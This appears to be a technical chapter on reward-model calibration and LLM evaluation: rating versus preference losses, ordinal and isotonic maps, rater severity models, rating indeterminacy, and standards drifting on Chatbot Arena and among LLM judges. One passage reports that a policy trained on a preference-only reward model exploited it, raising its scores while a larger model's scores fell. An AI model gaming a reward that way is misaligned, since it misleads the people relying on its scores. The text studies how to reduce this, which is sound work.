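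Whether people judge responses by rating or by preference can affect which reward model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its preferences, used each to pick the best of 64 responses, and compared the results with those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged by preference, the preference-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the preference-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.0, which is effectively equal given that there were only 553 prompts. The preference-trained model had nearly twice as many training examples, which may explain its lead when people judged by preference but not why that lead disappeared when they judged by rating.

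### Training on ratings and preferences together

The simplest way to combine the two is to add their losses. For a pair with human ratings $h_c$ and $h_r$, a reward model could minimise

$$-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) + \lambda\big[(r_c - h_c)^2 + (r_r - h_r)^2\big]$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much the ratings count. The second term fixes the level, as it did when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on ratings.

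However, the two terms use different units. If 95% of raters prefer the better response, the first term is lowest at a gap of 2.9, while ratings of 4 and 3 correspond to a gap of 1, so a model with a single score can't fit both exactly. Multiplying the gap in the first term by a learned constant would let the model fit both, at least when the ratio between the two units is similar for most pairs.

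Wang and colleagues' best reward model was trained first on ratings and then on graded preferences. Training on the preferences with the weighted loss added 0.7 points on RewardBench, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights added another 0.4. The plain and margin losses added nothing, so the benefit of combining the two kinds of data was small and depended on the loss.

The order of the training stages affects the absolute level of the scores, because nothing in the second stage kept them on the ratings' 0-to-4 scale. This did no harm in reinforcement learning, where the absolute level doesn't matter. A language model trained on these scores rose from 55.7% to 85.0% on Arena-Hard. A developer who needs a threshold should keep the ratings in the loss until the end of training.

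*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one network with two outputs, so preference scores and ratings don't need the same units. The first output is a preference score, trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second, trained by least squares, predicts ratings for several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The outputs share everything except their final layer, and the two datasets don't need to contain the same prompts.

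Each output became better at ordering responses. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the preference score's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.2% to 71.0% with 40,000 preferences, and from 68.2% to 72.8% with 400,000. The mean of the predicted ratings gained more, between 4.4 and 13.9 points in four set-ups. These gains are useful for teams with few ratings, because preferences are easier to collect. However, they may not come from joint training itself, since the jointly trained models also saw more data than the models trained on ratings alone.

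Joint training also made the reward model harder to exploit. When the researchers trained a language model on scores from a reward model trained only on preferences, those scores kept rising, but the scores a larger reward model gave the responses eventually fell. When they used the jointly trained reward model instead, both sets of scores kept rising.

None of these tests measured the level. The preference output still has a free constant for each prompt, so an acceptance threshold would have to use the predicted ratings. It should use helpfulness or correctness rather than the mean of all the attributes, because a mean that includes verbosity gives credit for length. Zhang and colleagues prove that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average rating, of the form $r_{\text{rating}} \ge c\, r_{\text{preference}} - \varepsilon$. But they assume that the network's internal features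 are bounded, which keeps both outputs within a finite range. The inequality is therefore always true for a large enough $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is of little use unless $\varepsilon$ is small.

LLM judges can also learn from both kinds of data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that gives each of two responses a helpfulness score and names the better one. The training reward adds 4 points for the correct winner, subtracts points for scores far from their targets, and subtracts another half point if the scores contradict the choice. If both helpfulness scores are a point too high, the penalty is only 0.6, so the reward depends much more on order than on level. The scores still matter, because in 78% of cases all the judge's attempts at a pair chose the same response, and the reward for the correct winner then gave it nothing to learn from.

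### Converting finished scores into categories

A developer may already have a reward model and not want to retrain it. In that case people can rate a few hundred responses, and the developer can fit a map from the model's scores to the human categories. One option is ordinal regression with the finished score as the only input:

$$P(\text{label} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - a\,r)$$

The fit estimates the cut points $\zeta_k$ and a multiplier $a$, which converts the reward model's unit into the raters'. With two categories, the fitted curve is logistic, like the one *WildReward* fits to score gaps, but it is applied to single scores.

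*Isotonic regression* makes fewer assumptions. Among all curves that never fall as the score rises, it picks the one that fits the labels with the least squared error. Suppose five responses, ordered from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 0 means bad and 1 means good. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With hundreds of labels, the result is a staircase of estimated probabilities. The method can follow any rising curve, but it needs more data than a method that estimates three or four numbers.

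Either method should use ratings of responses that the reward model didn't see in training. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't do this when they fitted cut points afterwards.

Both methods preserve order, and this limits what they can repair. Suppose a reward model scores limericks 4 points too high compared with tax answers:

| Response | Score | Human label | Isotonic estimate of P(good) |
|---|---|---|---|
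| Bad tax answer | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good tax answer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bad limerick | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good limerick | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A non-decreasing map has to give the bad limerick at least as high a value as the good tax answer, so any threshold that accepts the tax answer also accepts the bad limerick. The estimate of 0.5 for the middle two responses is right only on average, and only for this mix of prompts. If limericks became four times as common as tax answers, only 20% of the responses in the middle group would be good. Such a map also can't correct the order of two responses to the same prompt if the reward model ranks them incorrectly.

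Fitting separate maps for tax questions and limericks solves the problem in this example, but it requires ratings for every kind of prompt and doesn't correct for differences between one tax question and another. For a fixed set of test prompts, a developer can correct for these differences by having people find one borderline acceptable response to each prompt. Subtracting that response's score from the others removes the prompt's constant, so a positive result means better than borderline. New prompts from users have no such reference response, so the level has to come from a model that learned it from ratings or rejections.

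## How raters' standards differ and change

Ratings and rejections can set the level of a reward model's scores, but only relative to the standards of the people or models that gave them. A harsh rater has higher cut points, so a response must be better to get the label "normal" from that rater than from a lenient one.

### Telling a harsh rater from a poor response

Suppose Anna labels responses from model X and Ben labels responses from model Y. Each calls 18% bad, 44% normal and 38% good, so the models look equally good. Ordered logit predicts these shares if responses score 0.5 and the cut points are −1 and 1, but also if responses score 1.5 and the cut points are 0 and 2. Y's responses could therefore be a full point better than X's if Ben is a point stricter than Anna. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, because the probabilities depend only on the differences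 between the score and the cut points.

Responses that both raters label can settle it. Suppose Anna and Ben also label the same 100 responses:

| Responses | Rater | Bad | Normal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From X | Anna | 18% | 44% | 38% |
| From Y | Ben | 18% | 44% | 38% |
| Shared | Anna | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Shared | Ben | 50% | 38% | 12% |

On the shared responses, the log-odds of a bad label are −1 for Anna and 0 for Ben, and the log-odds of a label below good are 1 for Anna and 2 for Ben. Both of Ben's cut points are therefore one point higher than Anna's, so Y's responses score one point more than X's. (For simplicity, all responses in a group have the same score here. A real analysis would estimate a score for each.) Estimated from the bad labels alone, this difference has a standard error of about 0.3, so a handful of shared responses wouldn't be enough to estimate it precisely.

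The calculation assumes that Ben is as strict with Y's responses as with the shared ones. A team without shared responses needs a different assumption. For example, if it assigns responses to raters at random, it can assume that each rater's batch is about equally good on average, so differences between the raters' average labels mostly reflect their standards.

### Models with a severity for each rater

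The simplest extension of the cumulative link model adds one number per rater:

$$P(\text{label}_{ij} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k + \rho_j - s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\rho_j$ is the *severity* of rater $j$, which moves all of that rater's cut points up or down together. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* includes such a shift for each participant and assumes the shifts follow a normal distribution centred on 0. This assumption keeps a rater with only a few labels from looking extreme. It also makes the average participant the standard, even if that participant is too lenient.

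Raters may also space the categories differently, in which case each needs their own cut points $\zeta_{jk}$. The *graded response model*, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, adds a number for how consistently each rater applies them:

$$P(\text{label}_{ij} > k) = \sigma\big(a_j(s_i - \zeta_{jk})\big)$$

A rater with a *discrimination* $a_j$ of 2 puts a response one point above a cut point on the correct side 88% of the time, compared with 62% for a rater with a discrimination of 0.5.

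*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses this model to test seven LLM judges. It treats four versions of a prompt (the original and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms) as four raters of the same responses. Each response keeps the same latent score across versions, so any effect of the wording appears in the cut points and discriminations. The paper measures how much the spread of latent scores within each rating varies between versions, and accepts a variation of up to 10%. For helpfulness on HelpSteer2, the variation was 8% for GPT-4o and 30% for GPT-4o mini. No judge was acceptable on every criterion.

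The paper also compares the latent scores estimated from each judge with those from people, and suggests that a large distance between the two distributions can reveal a judge that is too strict or too lenient. This is doubtful, because the model assumes that the latent scores are centred on 0. Uniform strictness would therefore mostly raise a judge's cut points and leave its latent scores where they were.

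Michael Linacre introduced the *many-facet Rasch model*, the adjacent-category model that Katoch and colleagues recommend for leaderboards, in 1989. It has separate terms for the rater and the quality being rated:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{label} = k+1)}{P(\text{label} = k)} = s_i - \delta_d - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

The difficulty $\delta_d$ allows high marks to be rarer for accuracy than for clarity, and $\tau_k$ is the cut point between neighbouring categories. The severity term prevents a model from outranking a better one just because its judge was lenient. The standard version assumes that all raters are equally consistent.

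These models need overlap between the items that different raters score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that if a group of raters scores only items that no one outside the group scores, the group can't be compared reliably with the other raters. The overlap can be indirect. If Anna and Ben score some of the same responses, and Ben and Carla both score some others, the model can compare Anna with Carla, although the errors of the two comparisons add up.

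*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one many-facet model to people's ratings of summaries and another to LLM judges' ratings. Each fit has its own zero point, so the results show how strict raters are compared with others in their group, but not whether the judges are stricter than the people.

### Severity in people and LLM judges

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries by 19 systems, on scales from 1 to 7. They gave each rater separate cut points, which helps to distinguish a severe rater from one who avoids the ends of the scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

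Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking. A T5 model had the highest raw average among the language models, but after the adjustment two systems trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of summaries written by people. This result calls for caution because most raters who judged an article rated all 19 summaries of it, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's ratings by about the same amount and left the ranking unchanged. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each system because they couldn't estimate a joint version, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

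LLM judges differ in severity much more than trained human raters do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian university entrance exam from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, though their scores correlated almost equally with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53). On four sets of English essays, the averages of eleven judges spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of the two trained people who scored each set differed by about 1%. The standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large among the judges, so the gap isn't only due to comparing a range over eleven judges with a difference between two people.

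Subtracting a judge's average error corrects the average level of its scores but not its disagreements with people about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from the judge Nova Lite. Sunkavalli estimated the judge's average error from 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it. These wrong fails dropped to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

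A rater's severity may also depend on the response. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, and on another they were more lenient on strong essays. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models rated online comments for hatefulness, and how readily a model rated a comment as hateful often depended on which group the comment targeted. In such cases, a single severity value for each rater is only an average.

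Sachdeva and Boudol avoided the problem of separate zero points by *anchoring*. They took the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties from a model fitted to people's ratings, held them fixed, and estimated only the language models' severities and cut points. All nine language models were more likely than the median person to call a given comment hateful.

Their results also show that raters can agree without using every category properly. On a question about violence, the language models' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, but when the researchers fitted a scale to these ratings alone, the cut points were out of order. In an adjacent-category model, this means at least one category is never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. Merging neighbouring categories would be a reasonable fix.

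### When more than one category is defensible

All these models treat differences between raters as something to correct, but sometimes the instructions allow more than one rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a single rater considers several ratings reasonable. For instance, a bare "84 °C" in answer to the Mont Blanc question could be rated "good" if a complete answer needs only the temperature, or "normal" if it also needs an explanation.

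Suppose Anna and Ben both think that a response could defensibly be labelled either "good" or "normal". If they have to choose one, Anna might give the response the benefit of the doubt and choose "good", while Ben chooses "normal". A severity model would then estimate that Ben is stricter, although they hold the same view of the response.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for the set of all labels they consider reasonable. They prove that the distribution of these sets can be recovered from single labels only if the scale has an option for every possible set and raters know to use it. Three categories would require seven options, including "good or normal" and "any of the three", so letting raters tick several boxes is simpler.

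Letting raters choose several labels instead of one can change which LLM judge seems best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight language models on eleven rating tasks. On a task about toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first and Mistral Small seventh when people and models had to choose one label. When they could choose several, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well than Mistral's did. Allowing several labels also lets the developer decide how to handle doubtful cases. A medical product might hide all responses that raters consider "normal or bad", while a limerick generator could show them.

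### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

A rater's severity can also drift over time and needs monitoring (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). The usual models assume that it stays constant over time, but the *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) drops this assumption. If Anna becomes stricter between March and June, her labels from the two months are like labels from two different raters, and responses that she labels in both months can reveal the difference.

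Chatbot Arena provided a large natural experiment of this kind. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models, meaning dated versions or models with public weights.

The main analysis fits a straight line to each pair's rejections over time:

$$\text{both bad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months} + \text{error}$$

Each pair has its own starting level $\alpha$, so a change in the mix of models can't produce the trend $\beta$. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), and by 1.91 points a month in 2024. It rose in all 14 pairs that met at least 50 times in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. In Rho and Lee's model of rejection, this increase is equivalent to raising the threshold by 0.5. A response that voters would once have accepted half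 the time when shown alone would then be accepted only 38% of the time.

Voters' preferences between the two answers were stable by comparison. Among 2024 votes for one of the two answers, the share won by the stronger model changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. The evidence of stability is weaker for 2023, when the stronger model's share fell during the first months, which had few votes, and then settled about 5 points below its starting level. But 92% of the votes date from 2024, when preferences stayed stable while the level of the ratings changed.

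#### Controls for prompts, models and voters

More rejections could also mean that people were asking harder questions, that companies were running the models differently, or that the website had changed. Chen and colleagues tested these explanations by adding controls or restricting the data:

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
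| With controls for the prompt's language, type and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with public weights only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answer length stayed stable | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
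| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The last three rows show that a changing mix of voters can't explain the whole rise. The same voters became harsher, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. The estimate for the same voter on the same pair is less precise, with a standard error of 0.68, because it uses only 11,642 votes. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people, and a "newcomer" may be a regular visitor on a new connection.

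The controls for prompts are good but incomplete, because the log doesn't contain the text of the prompts or answers. An unchanged model has no information about events after its training, so its answers about current affairs get worse over time. This decline may account for some of the rise, and a tag for prompt difficulty wouldn't necessarily capture it.

Voters' standards rose as the models improved between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from the end of this period would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the start, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was about the same, at 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

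#### Correcting one pair with the others

If voters become harsher towards all models at once, votes on some unchanged models can correct the votes on others. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 unchanged models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months:

1. They set aside all the votes on one model's pairs.
2. They used the remaining pairs to estimate how much more often voters rejected both answers in each month.
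3. They subtracted these monthly amounts from the votes they had set aside, and estimated the trend that was left.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models, but the correction didn't work perfectly for every model.

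### Why standards may have risen

Chen and colleagues explain the drift with two psychological theories from the 1960s. One is Harry Helson's *adaptation-level theory*, which holds that people judge things against a reference level that combines their past experiences. Suppose a visitor has seen answers with qualities of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the reference level is the average, 5, an answer of quality 6 is above it. After better models arrive, the visitor might have seen answers with qualities of 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The average is then 6.6, so the same answer is below the reference level.

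Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory* says that a rating depends on two things: where an item lies between the worst and the best that the person has encountered, and what share of the other items it beats. In its usual form, the judgement is a weighted average of the two:

$$J = w\,\frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}} + (1 - w)\,\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $q$ is the item's quality, $N$ is the number of items, and the worst item has rank 1. With equal weights, the answer of quality 6 gets $(0.67 + 0.75)/2 = 0.71$ in the visitor's earlier experience and $(0.50 + 0.25)/2 = 0.38$ in the later one. If the visitor divides the scale from 0 to 1 into three equal parts, the answer drops from good to normal.

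Both theories predict that an unchanged model will get worse ratings as other models improve. They also fit the results for newcomers, who may have used better models elsewhere before their first vote. A slowly changing reference level would also explain why voters weren't harsher immediately after seeing a strong model on the site. Under range-frequency theory, a new best model should have an extra effect because it extends the range. The evidence for this is mixed. Rejections of unchanged pairs fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024 but rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May.

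The data don't show that better models caused the change in standards, because the log doesn't record which other models each voter had used. The average strength of the models on the site also rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months could explain the change equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people use either a stronger or a weaker model and then rate the same saved answers.

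When voters reject more answers, the votes also can't show whether they now expect more or have learned to spot invented references and faulty code that they used to miss. Answers with known flaws could help to separate the two explanations. Voters have become better at spotting flaws if they find more of them than before, and have raised their standard if they find the same flaws but reject more answers.

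The log ends in August 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. Raters' standards may have kept rising or may have levelled off for tasks that most models now do well.

### Removing the drift or following it

Chen and colleagues recommend that evaluation platforms keep some unchanged models in use as references and measure how their ratings drift. Saved answers to fixed prompts would be better, because they also rule out changes in the prompts. However, if people's needs have grown, correcting for the drift would hide a real fall in satisfaction. The paper therefore proposes reporting two measures, one by a fixed standard and one by the current standard.

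Suppose users accept 80% of a chatbot's answers in January and 74% in June, while their acceptance of a fixed set of saved answers falls from 85% to 78%. In log-odds, acceptance fell by 0.34 for the chatbot and by 0.47 for the saved answers. By the January standard, the chatbot has therefore improved by 0.13, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of 82%. The developer can report this 82% to show that the latest update didn't damage the chatbot, along with the 74% by the June standard to show that users are nevertheless less satisfied.

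Chen and colleagues subtracted percentage points, which worked well for their pairs but can give rates below 0% or above 100% when the original rates are near those limits. Using log-odds avoids this. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a rejection rate of 50% to 62%, but raises a rate of 3% only to about 5%.

The fixed-standard measure can mislead if users' standards changed because they began checking answers more closely. Users who missed a wrong drug dose in January but notice it in June are right to reject the answer, and adjusting their June votes to match January's would restore the mistake. For a clear factual error, rechecking the older labels is better than adjusting the newer ones.

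The same choice affects training data. A reward model trained on responses labelled acceptable or unacceptable over several years learns a mixture of standards, and a threshold based on old labels may let through answers that users no longer accept. Recording the date of each label lets a developer estimate the drift later. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking raters for both a forced choice and a judgement of acceptability in every comparison, which would record the order and the level separately.

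An LLM judge's standards can change suddenly when a company releases a new version, though they don't shift gradually as the judge sees better answers. In Sunkavalli's study, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced version 4.5. Recalibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed almost all of this false decline. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would have detected four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. One model became unavailable during the study, so a team should save its judge's scores for the reference essays while it still has access to the model.
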